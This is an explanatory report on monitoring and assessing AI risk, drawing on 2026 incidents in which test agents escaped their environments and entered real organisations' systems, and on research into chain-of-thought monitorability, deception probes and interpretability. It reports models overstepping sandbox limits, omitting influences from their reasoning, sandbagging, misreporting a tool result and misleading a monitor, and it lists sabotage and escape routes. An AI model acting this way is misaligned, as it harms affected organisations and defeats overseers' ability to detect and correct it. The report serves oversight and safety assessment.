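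Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 stored test runs that found six in which a model had entered the systems of real organisations. A random 1% sample of those runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six.

Operators can do much better by first selecting the runs most likely to be bad. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, it first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. That left 9.2 million, which its language model Claude reviewed. At five minutes each, human review would have taken more than 400 person-years. The search found the incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

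A targeted search finds only what passes its first filter. Anthropic's earlier, smaller search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, including the January incident. The bank should therefore review all runs with a warning sign, such as an approval within ten seconds, and a random sample of the rest to look for unexpected problems.

### Reconstructing a failure

Suppose the refused applicant complains that she paid off one of her loans in March. The trace shows that the credit agency reported repayments of €1,800 a month, including €600 for that loan. Her true debt ratio was 1,200 ÷ 4,000, or 30%, well below the limit. The agent calculated correctly from an outdated figure, and no step produced an error message.

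To confirm the cause, an engineer can repeat step 3 with the same model version, the same policy and the correct ratio. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the engineer should run the step perhaps 20 times with each ratio. If the agent always refuses at 45% and always approves at 30%, the outdated record caused the refusal. The bank can then search its other traces for applicants who recently repaid loans. If the vendor has withdrawn Lender 7.2, the engineer can't repeat the step and the explanation remains a plausible guess.

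Complete records don't guarantee a correct diagnosis. Sisodia describes a Microsoft and university project that gave AI agents the same metrics, logs and traces from faulty cloud services. The agents differed widely in how accurately they identified the cause, and Sisodia concludes that interpretation was a bigger obstacle than a lack of data.

### How records fail

Steps missing from a log are dangerous because reviewers can mistake the gap for a period when nothing happened. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an extreme case. An Anthropic setting, meant only for internal use, switched off both the filters against help with biological weapons and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations to reviewers. It applied to about 50,000 contractors for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic later checked the raw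 transcripts, which had survived, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But it concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Operators can look for such gaps by comparing two independent counts. If the bank's invoice covers 10,000 runs and its log contains 9,400, 600 runs are missing from the log. Operators can also occasionally carry out a forbidden action on purpose and check that an alert arrives.

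Records may also exist but belong to different organisations. Piernot notes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the thresholds that shaped the result. The supplier may have some of this information and another firm the rest. Companies usually discover the problem only after a complaint, when they can produce the decision but not repeat it. They could discover it earlier by trying to reconstruct an old decision chosen at random. A contract should specify which records the supplier keeps, for how long, and how quickly it must hand them over. A shared reference number for each run lets the company and the supplier match their records.

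Wrong answers that produce no error message, like the refusal in the example, don't show up in technical records. They appear in complaints, staff corrections, or comparisons with what later happened. A model's confidence can sometimes help identify them. Sisodia reports that an MIT training method reduced the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy from 37 percentage points to 3 on one set of questions. A bank could send low-confidence answers to a person, but this wouldn't have helped the applicant, because the agent had no reason to doubt the credit agency's figure.

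Finally, detailed records conflict with privacy. The loan trace contains a person's income and debts, and EU data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. As a result, an investigator who opens a disputed trace may find the crucial field blank. Honeycomb, which sells software for analysing traces, suggests either filtering out sensitive data before the trace leaves the operator's systems, or storing the content elsewhere and putting only a reference to it in the trace. The second technique is better for reconstructing failures, because the bank can restrict who reads the content and delete it on its own schedule while keeping the sequence of steps.

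### How OpenAI and Anthropic noticed their incidents

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had left their test environments. In the cases from before September, the agents went on to enter the systems of other organisations. The companies' accounts show how long detection can take even at firms with plenty of expertise and stored records:

| Incident | Who or what noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
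| OpenAI, access to another company's servers from 11 July | A security alert on 19 July | 8 days |
| Anthropic, three incidents, the earliest in April | A review of stored runs on 23 and 24 July | Up to about three months |
| Anthropic, a fourth incident in January | A further search in August | About seven months |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Automatic monitoring | 15 minutes |

The delay in OpenAI's first incident is longer if counted from the first warning. An OpenAI team saw an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May, almost eight weeks before the alert. But the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't understand its significance. The agents entered the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July. tbreak's *OpenAI’s rogue agent exposed a dangerous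 monitoring gap* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI ran many evaluations at once, which made each one hard for staff to watch.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but they weren't running on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic for future incidents, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight from this one.

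Anthropic began its review only because OpenAI had made a public disclosure. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. According to Anthropic, the runs in its four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a live alert could have interrupted them. Its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour in tests on these cases. However, a separate monitor that reads the reasoning after a run would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as a simulation.

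Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's September incident, monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. An assessor should therefore ask for both the time to notice a fault and the time to stop it, and should expect evidence from drills for each. The four delays come only from incidents that somebody found, so they probably underestimate how long such events can stay hidden.

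Risk ratings should give different scores to stored records and monitored records. Anthropic's transcripts made it possible to find out what had happened, but they did not limit the harm while nobody was reading them. In failure mode and effects analysis, a system with a complete archive and no live checks should still get a poor detection rating.

The law gives companies little reason to search thoroughly for incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that companies have to report serious incidents only once they know about them. A company that searches its records thoroughly may therefore have to report more incidents than one that doesn't, and look worse. Regulators could reduce this disadvantage by also requiring companies to report how many of their runs they monitor, and how.

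## Reading a model's written reasoning

Logs and traces show what an AI system did, but often not why. A monitor, usually a second model, can look for a language model's reasons in its chain of thought. Developers have begun to rely on this text when they rate the risk of their own models.

### Why the text can reveal what an output hides

Suppose the bank's language model refuses an applicant, giving high debt as the reason. Its chain of thought might record that her debts are within the limit, that many people in her postcode have defaulted, and that debt would be easier to defend. A reviewer who saw only the refusal would have no reason to doubt that explanation.

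Such details appear because the model needs the written reasoning to solve hard problems. A language model computes each token in one pass through its layers, and a pass has a fixed number of steps. If a problem needs more steps, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it on the next pass. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives another reason. Training rewards the final answer and doesn't punish the reasoning, so a model has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look acceptable.

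Neither reason means the chain of thought is complete. Anything simple enough to fit into a single pass, such as a bias against one postcode, can affect the answer without appearing in the text.

### How often models leave out what influenced them

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by adding something to the prompt that could influence the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues nudged models towards wrong answers. Some prompts included sample questions whose right answer was always option A, and others included an answer suggested by the user. The user's suggestion had the larger effect, lowering accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks. The models' explanations gave other reasons and almost never mentioned the influence.

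Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked for it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to reason. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

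These figures are low, but following a hint doesn't take many steps, so they are better evidence about simple influences than about elaborate plans. Simple influences are the bank's main worry. A chain of thought that never mentions postcodes doesn't prove that postcodes had no effect. The bank can learn more by changing the postcode and seeing whether the decision changes.

Written reasoning can leave out steps and still be good enough for a monitor. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication, which any monitor can fill in. OpenAI therefore cares about faithfulness only where it affects monitorability.

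*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which monitoring can fail: the text lacks the relevant information, the text contains it in a form nobody can follow, or the monitor misjudges clear text. These failures need different remedies. A bank can replace a poor monitor with a better one, but no monitor can find the postcode if it never appears in the text.

### The case for keeping reasoning readable

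In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, make the best-known case for preserving readable reasoning. They argue that it offers a rare chance to catch an intention to misbehave before the model acts on it, and that developers could easily lose it. Some tasks are too hard for a model to solve without writing down its reasoning, but on easier tasks it only tends to do so, and that tendency could disappear.

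The threats include much more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and new designs that reason in internal numbers instead of words. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that training can also make written reasoning less informative. Korbak and colleagues therefore want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release a model.

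Researchers disagree about whether developers should train models to be monitorable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training improved monitorability whether or not it had already degraded, but leaves open whether the gains survive further training or attempts at evasion. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* scores whether a reader can follow a model's reasoning and whether the reasoning contains the steps the reader needs, and it advises developers not to train on those scores. A measure tends to become less trustworthy once people optimise for it. The two positions are compatible if developers train on one set of tests and check the result on another.

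OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* offers some reassurance about deliberate concealment, because a model that can't easily control its reasoning will have trouble disguising it. This could change as models improve, so a risk assessment should treat it as a finding about particular models.

### OpenAI's thirteen evaluations

OpenAI's 2025 study is the most systematic attempt to measure monitorability. It has 13 evaluations, which together cover 24 test environments, and they are of three kinds:

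| Kind | What the testers do | What the monitor has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change one thing in the input and see whether the model's behaviour changes | Evidence that the change was responsible |
| Process | Set a problem that has only a few valid solutions, which experts have listed | The steps the model took |
| Outcome-property | Measure a property of the result independently, such as cheating on a coding test | Evidence of that property in the reasoning or actions |

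Changing the postcode on a loan application would be an intervention test. A maths problem that can only be solved with certain theorems suits a process test. For an outcome-property test, OpenAI uses coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, so a model that appears to succeed must have cheated.

The monitor's score is the product of two rates:

$$\text{score}=\text{true-positive rate}\times\text{true-negative rate}$$

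The true-positive rate is the share the monitor flags among cases that have the property, and the true-negative rate is the share it clears among cases that don't. A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating runs and clears 95% of the honest ones scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. One that flags nothing clears every honest run but catches no cheating, so it scores 0 × 1 = 0. Flagging everything also scores 0. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so a score of 0.3 is barely better than chance.

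The score isn't enough for a risk rating. A monitor that flags 95% of cheating runs and clears 80% of honest ones also scores 0.76, but it misses a quarter as many. Suppose 100 runs in 100,000 are bad. The two monitors compare as follows:

| Monitor | Bad runs missed | False alarms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 80%, clears 95% | 20 | 4,995 | 0.76 |
| Flags 95%, clears 80% | 5 | 19,980 | 0.76 |

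An assessor who fears a rare disaster might prefer the second monitor, if the operator has enough staff to check nearly 20,000 false alarms. The assessor should therefore ask for both rates and an estimate of how common bad runs are.

### Telling a real influence from chance

Another difficulty with intervention tests is that a single decision doesn't reveal its cause. Suppose testers submit the same loan application 30 times with the original postcode and 30 times with a new one, and refusals rise from 12 to 27. About 15 of the 27 refusals are due to the new postcode. The other 12 would have happened anyway, and nobody can tell which they are. If the monitor attributes 18 of the 27 refusals to the postcode, it has correctly identified at least 6 of the 15 and perhaps all of them. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds for this kind of test.

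Chance can also produce an apparent effect where there is none. If the postcode has no influence, the second group will still contain more refusals than the first about half the time. OpenAI's original method kept such cases and scored the monitor as if there were an influence to find. Guan and colleagues corrected this by using 18 of the 30 runs in each group to decide whether the change had a real effect, and the other 12 to score the monitor.

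The correction overturned one of the study's more worrying results. In an evaluation of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can, monitorability had seemed to fall late in training. With the new method, too few valid cases remained after about step 600 to report a score, because the model had mostly stopped sandbagging. The apparent fall came from ordinary mistakes that had looked like concealment.

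### What makes a model easier to monitor

OpenAI found most of the leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and outputs. The clearest exception was a test of sycophancy (shifting judgement to please the user), where monitorability was very low.

Longer reasoning generally made models easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning made little difference in the two large training runs OpenAI followed, where monitorability rose in the early steps and then stayed roughly level. Two runs are limited evidence, and OpenAI acknowledges that much larger runs could have a different effect.

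A larger model can do more computation in each pass, so it may need to write out less of its reasoning. To study how size affects monitoring, OpenAI trained a family of models, using about 100 times more computing power for the initial training of the largest than of the smallest. It then trained them all further on the same maths, science and coding problems and compared models of equal ability. OpenAI found that a small model with long reasoning could come close to the ability of a large model with short reasoning while being easier to monitor.

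Choosing the smaller model can require more computing, slightly reduce ability, or both, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". If the small model has a tenth of the large one's weights but writes 20 times as many tokens, each answer takes about twice as much computing, and the user may wait longer. That could be acceptable for a loan decision, which can wait a minute. The evidence for this tradeoff is limited because OpenAI trained each model only once and tested the models on subjects close to their training.

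The bank could get more evidence at lower cost by asking a model follow-up questions after it has answered. OpenAI tested this with questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and found that it improved monitorability, especially after short reasoning. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning behind the reply rather than the reply itself. The bank could reserve such questions for decisions that have already raised an alert. More capable monitors also did better, and giving a monitor more time to think helped more when it could read the model's chain of thought.

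All these results come from tests, and models may recognise that they are being tested. As models improve, they may also misbehave less often in tests, which would leave fewer cases for measuring how well a monitor works.

### Comparing models in 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI released most of its evaluations and added results for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 and o3 to the documents that accompany those models. It promised to publish results for future leading models as long as readable reasoning remains an important part of its safety strategy. The original study also covered three models from other developers, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking, but newer models have replaced them.

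*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) used the public evaluations to compare Google's Gemma, which writes one token after another, with its DiffusionGemma, which refines many tokens together. The two were similarly monitorable, even though DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning on every evaluation. DiffusionGemma didn't misbehave on the only public outcome-property test, so the comparison covers only the other kinds of test. Still, the result suggests that a new design doesn't have to make reasoning harder to monitor.

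No ranking across developers would be reliable yet. Scores depend on the monitor as well as the model, and some of OpenAI's evaluations use private data that other developers don't have. The rules for excluding cases differ too. OpenAI reports an intervention score only if at least 10% of the problems show a positive effect, while *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) keeps cases in which the intervention changes the output at least 5% of the time. To compare two models, an assessor has to run the same evaluations on both with the same monitor.

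### Anthropic's claim about opaque reasoning

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, shows how a developer can build a risk rating on readable reasoning. It considers whether Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic's staff used heavily, might sabotage their work in a way that leads to catastrophe. It rates this risk "very low but not negligible", based on four claims:

1. Anthropic's training methods are unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
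2. Tests of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of such goals.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
4. Opus 4.6 has a limited ability to reason opaquely and to carry out complex long-term plans, so it would struggle to do ambitious harm under monitoring.

Opaque reasoning is reasoning that doesn't appear legibly in anything the model writes. Anthropic doesn't assume that chains of thought are faithful. It cites the studies by Turpin and Chen, and accepts that reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect harmful intentions in general. Its argument depends only on the weaker premise that a model can't reason about a topic through a long series of steps without writing legibly about it.

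Several experiments support this premise. Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. If it had been hiding information in the exact wording, the paraphrase should have destroyed it and lowered the score. Anthropic also tested the model on maths problems with no written reasoning. It succeeded half the time on problems that take people about 2.4 minutes, or 3.3 minutes if the prompt repeated the problem five times.

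Repetition shouldn't help a model that does all its reasoning in words, but it does, so some computation takes place outside the written reasoning. Even meaningless filler, such as a string of numbers, helps a little. Anthropic believes this hidden computation runs almost entirely in parallel and can't build one step on another, which would make it a poor way to plan sabotage.

In a further test, SHADE-Arena, the model had to complete a secret task while appearing to work only on an ordinary one. It succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning, and 16% of the time without written reasoning. An 18% success rate is more reassuring if a plan needs several successes than if it needs only one. A plan that needs five in a row would have a 0.02% chance of working, assuming the steps are independent. Anthropic doesn't regard these results as strong evidence, partly because it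 has no human results to compare them with.

The evidence about maths is good, but Anthropic has no broad tests of which sabotage-related tasks the model can do without written reasoning. Anthropic also expects that the model doesn't generally put coded content in its output, but says it has no direct evidence for this. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed a nearly identical version of the argument and found the evidence generally clear, but had concerns about the strength of the reasoning in several places.

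### What would follow if the claim failed

Anthropic describes eight routes by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe. Each one requires different behaviour from the model, and monitoring offers different amounts of protection:

| Route | How often the model must misbehave | Complexity of the actions | Protection from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose | High | Low | Weak |
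| Sabotaging selected safety research | Low | High | Moderate |
| Hiding back doors in code | Low | High | Moderate |
| Poisoning future models' training data | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Escaping and operating independently | Low | High | Moderate |
| Running secretly inside the company | Moderate | High | Weak |
| Sabotaging other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate |
| Sabotaging government decisions | High | Moderate | Weak |

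If Opus 4.6 could plan at length without writing anything down, the four routes that involve highly complex actions would become much more plausible. A monitor might see only the final action, with no earlier text revealing the plan. The third claim would also weaken, since a model that can reason secretly can better hide its goals during tests. The rating would then depend more on Anthropic's training methods, human review of code, and security controls such as limits on how fast data can leave its network.

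The first route, doing a task badly, would change least. It takes little planning, and Anthropic already accepts that a model might do it without mentioning it. The argument here depends mainly on the model having no inclination to sabotage, which readable reasoning can't establish.

Anthropic's monitoring also had limits. For more than 90% of employees, an AI supervisor checked at least 10% of the model's code edits and commands. In one test, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks. In real use, it raised about 10,000 flags a week, which other models filtered and summarised. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Even if the model must reveal its plans in text, this offers less protection when people read so little of that text.

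One supporting argument later turned out to be wrong. The February report stated that Anthropic didn't train models in ways that directly encouraged their reasoning to look a particular way. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic later disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, the software that scores a model during training. The disclosure concerned a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, but the error had also affected Opus 4.6, and an earlier error had exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought. These errors don't prove that the model's reasoning became misleading, but they remove a reason for trusting it. Assessors should ask developers how they check for such exposure.

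### From "very low" to "low"

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview kept the rating at "very low" but put the risk higher than for earlier models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also considered the model's "covert" capabilities when judging its risk. The August risk report then raised the rating to "low". Anthropic attributes the change to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures", which concerned cybersecurity tests in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. The higher rating fits the view that opaque systems are rated as riskier because assessors are less certain about them, since Anthropic had become less confident in its own assessment.

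The August report's argument also depends more openly on how well models can hide their reasoning and actions. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says the report's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning opaquely, leaving things out of the chain of thought, disguising actions, and misbehaving only at selected moments. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

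thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but doubts the evidence, which comes largely from tests that a covert model might recognise. He also objects that Anthropic failed to notice its test agents' internet access until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review. This objection is persuasive, because the argument assumes that someone will notice what a model writes. Even a monitor that reads the text can be misled, like the one that took a real environment for a simulation.

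### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the two things to prove

OpenAI treats readable reasoning as a safeguard to measure and preserve. It monitors chains of thought to catch cheating by its models and misbehaviour by the agents its staff use, and it aims to avoid putting strong training pressure on that reasoning. It is still unsure whether such monitoring can play a major role in controlling future systems.

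Google DeepMind accounted for the possible loss of readable reasoning in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. At the lower of two levels, a model could undermine human control if nobody added safeguards, and automatic monitoring of its chain of thought could be an adequate response. At the higher level, the model could undermine control despite such monitoring, so the developer needs other protections. With these levels, a developer can know in advance when a chain of thought that shows no sign of a problem should no longer lower a risk rating.

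*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says a developer would have to prove two things before relying on a model's written reasoning. The model must be unable to cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down, and monitors must be able to detect dangerous reasoning when it does. Anthropic's 2.4-minute figure is a partial measure of what a model can do without writing, which bears on the first condition, and OpenAI's score bears on the second. Both measurements need regular updates, because if a later model could solve two-hour problems without writing anything, even a perfect monitor score would no longer justify a low risk rating.

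## Looking inside a model with interpretability tools

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought can find only what the model writes down. This limitation may grow. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Interpretability tools examine the computation that produces the text. They need white-box access, so for most leading models only the developer can use them.

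These tools work on activations, the numbers that a network's units produce when it processes an input. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, activations change with every input. A loan application that passes through two layers of 200 units each produces 400 activations before the final score, and a large language model produces thousands at every layer for each token. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to neural activity in the brain, which is also hard to decode. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because networks spread each concept over many units and use each unit for many concepts. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many activations.

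### Probes

A probe tests for one pattern. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results, and raises an alert if the total exceeds a threshold *t*:

$$w_1a_1+w_2a_2+\dots+w_na_n>t$$

If three activations are 1.2, 0.4 and 2.0, and the probe's weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, the weighted sum is 2.4 − 0.4 + 1.0 = 3.0. This would trigger an alert if the threshold were 2.5. Researchers collect examples with and without some property, such as dishonest and honest answers, and choose the weights that best separate the two groups.

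In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a probe on simple examples of honest and dishonest statements, then tested it on more realistic cases, such as a model that hides insider trading from its manager. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, the probe flagged 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

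Probes take almost no extra computation to run, because the model computes the activations anyway. The model in Apollo's study has about 70 billion weights and 8,192 activations per layer, so a probe on one layer adds about 8,000 multiplications per token to the model's 70 billion. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie and colleagues found that probes did about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the computation. Collecting good examples takes more effort, since nobody has many real cases of serious deception.

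Google DeepMind uses probes in public versions of its Gemini models to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár et al., 2026) describes the work behind them. Probes trained on short conversations often failed on long ones until the team redesigned the probes. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines probes with separate classifier models to block requests for dangerous help. This system used one-fortieth as much computing as Anthropic's baseline classifier and refused 0.05% of real traffic.

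A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Suppose a probe detects the applicant's postcode inside the bank's language model. An engineer can subtract the postcode pattern from the activations while the model runs, then compare the decisions. If fewer applicants are refused, the pattern influenced the decisions. If nothing changes, the model may not use the postcode, or its activations may contain a second copy that the probe missed.

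Probes can also learn the wrong pattern. A probe trained to detect lies may instead learn to recognise the topic of dishonesty, so it might flag a detective story and miss a polite, well-constructed deception. Results on new kinds of data therefore matter more than results on the training examples.

More elaborate probes can recover whole statements. Sisodia describes a method by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt that finds names and occupations in the activations, matches them, and assembles statements such as "Greg is a nurse". The researchers tested it on models affected by injected instructions, planted back doors or gender bias, and in all three settings the recovered statements were more faithful than the model's own answers. Such probes could reveal that a model has the right information and misreports it, but only for the types of statement that researchers prepared them to find.

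### When bad cases are rare

A probe's usefulness depends on how common deception is, even if it detects 95% of deceptive runs and falsely flags only 1% of harmless ones. Suppose 100 runs in a million are deceptive. The probe flags 95 of them, along with 1% of the 999,900 harmless runs, which is 9,999. Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts, or 0.9%, are real. At five minutes per alert, one person would need about 840 hours to review them all.

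Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more of the bad runs. The lower two rows of this table use invented rates to show the effect:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Bad runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 60% | 0.01% | 60 | 100 | 37.5% |

A better solution is to send the probe's alerts to a slower and more accurate check. If that check catches 90% of the real cases it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones, about 86 real cases and 100 false alarms remain. A person can review 186 alerts in two days. Anthropic's classifiers work this way, using a screen that needs little compute for all traffic and one that needs more for suspicious exchanges. The calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If both flag detective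 stories as deception, the slower check will remove far fewer false alarms.

An assessor also can't tell from the number of alerts whether a model is ever deceptive. If the model never deceived anyone, the probe would still raise about 10,000 alerts in a million runs, and chance alone would make that number vary with a standard deviation of about 100. A model that deceives in 100 runs would produce only 94 more alerts on average, which is less than one standard deviation. Somebody therefore has to investigate the individual alerts.

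### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a property that somebody has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder can suggest properties that nobody had in mind. It is a small network that breaks each list of activations into a few parts, called features, chosen from a large dictionary that it learns during training. If *x* is the list of activations, the autoencoder calculates how active each feature is, then uses those values, *f*, to build an approximate copy of the list, *x̂*:

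$$f=\max(0,\;W_{\text{in}}x+b_{\text{in}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{out}}f+b_{\text{out}}$$

Training adjusts the weights *W* and the constants *b* to minimise

$$\underbrace{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}_{\text{reconstruction}}+\underbrace{\lambda\sum_i f_i}_{\text{sparsity}}$$

The reconstruction term is the error in the copy. The sparsity term penalises the total activity of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. If *λ* is 0.05, a copy built from two features might have an error of 0.10 and a total activity of 2, for a loss of 0.10 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.20. A copy built from 20 features might have an error of 0.02 but a total activity of 6, for a loss of 0.32. Training minimises the loss, so it leads to the simpler copy even though that copy is less accurate.

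Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, reports features named "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". These names are human guesses and can be too broad. For example, a feature named "debt" might respond to credit cards and overdrafts but not to mortgages, so an assessor who relied on it to find debt would miss mortgages.

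Researchers check whether a feature is named correctly by raising or lowering it while the model runs. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They studied models that had become broadly malicious after training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature associated with toxic characters in fiction and other texts. Adding it to a normal model produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the malicious models made them behave better. This tells an assessor more than a list of bad answers does, because they could monitor the same feature for signs of the problem in another training run.

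Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results on practical tasks. In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried using them to detect harmful requests. An ordinary probe did almost perfectly, even on types of request missing from its training data, while probes built on autoencoder features did worse. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of probe on 113 datasets, including some with few examples or wrong labels. The probes built on autoencoder features did better on some datasets but gave no consistent improvement. These results suggest using an ordinary probe when the assessor can name the problem and has examples of it, and a sparse autoencoder when looking for problems nobody has named.

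Sparse autoencoders also take far more computing than probes. Building Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of more than 400 autoencoders, took about 15% as much computing as training one of the models it covers. Their copies of a model's activations are also incomplete. When OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with an autoencoder's copies in 2024, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing. Nobody can rule out that the copies also lost information relevant to safety.

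### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how the model got from its input to its answer on a single prompt, which a list of active features doesn't show. Researchers run the model, express its activations as features, and estimate how much each feature contributed to later ones. In the simplest case, a contribution is the feature's activity multiplied by the strength of its connection to the later feature. Researchers then remove the weak connections and draw the rest as a diagram.

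Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a case where this kind of diagram helped. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. A trace would show that it had misreported the tool's result, but not why. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem. The final answer depended partly on the tool's result, but more on this early calculation.

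The finding affects what an assessor should test next. If the model had planned to deceive the user, the assessor should look for other deceptions. If it had relied on its own arithmetic over the tool's result, the assessor would instead test it on surprising tool results. This fault is still serious, because it could also lead the model to ignore a correct tool.

Researchers can check a graph by changing the features it identifies as important. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph suggested that the model had first identified Texas and then its capital, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step.

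Anthropic estimated in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so a graph of one fair loan decision doesn't show that the next decision will be fair. And the features come from an imperfect copy of the model, so an important step may be missing from the graph. Large gaps appear as unexplained contributions, which an assessor should ask about.

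### Describing activations in words

Natural language autoencoders, introduced in May 2026, describe a model's activations in text that anyone can read. They consist of two language models. One writes a description of a list of activations, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activations closer to the originals, so the descriptions have to contain information about the activations.

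Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the share of variation in the activations that the rebuilt versions reproduce. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, so 20 to 40% of the variation was still missing. The researchers also worried that the two models might pass information through the descriptions in a code that people can't read, so they tried paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

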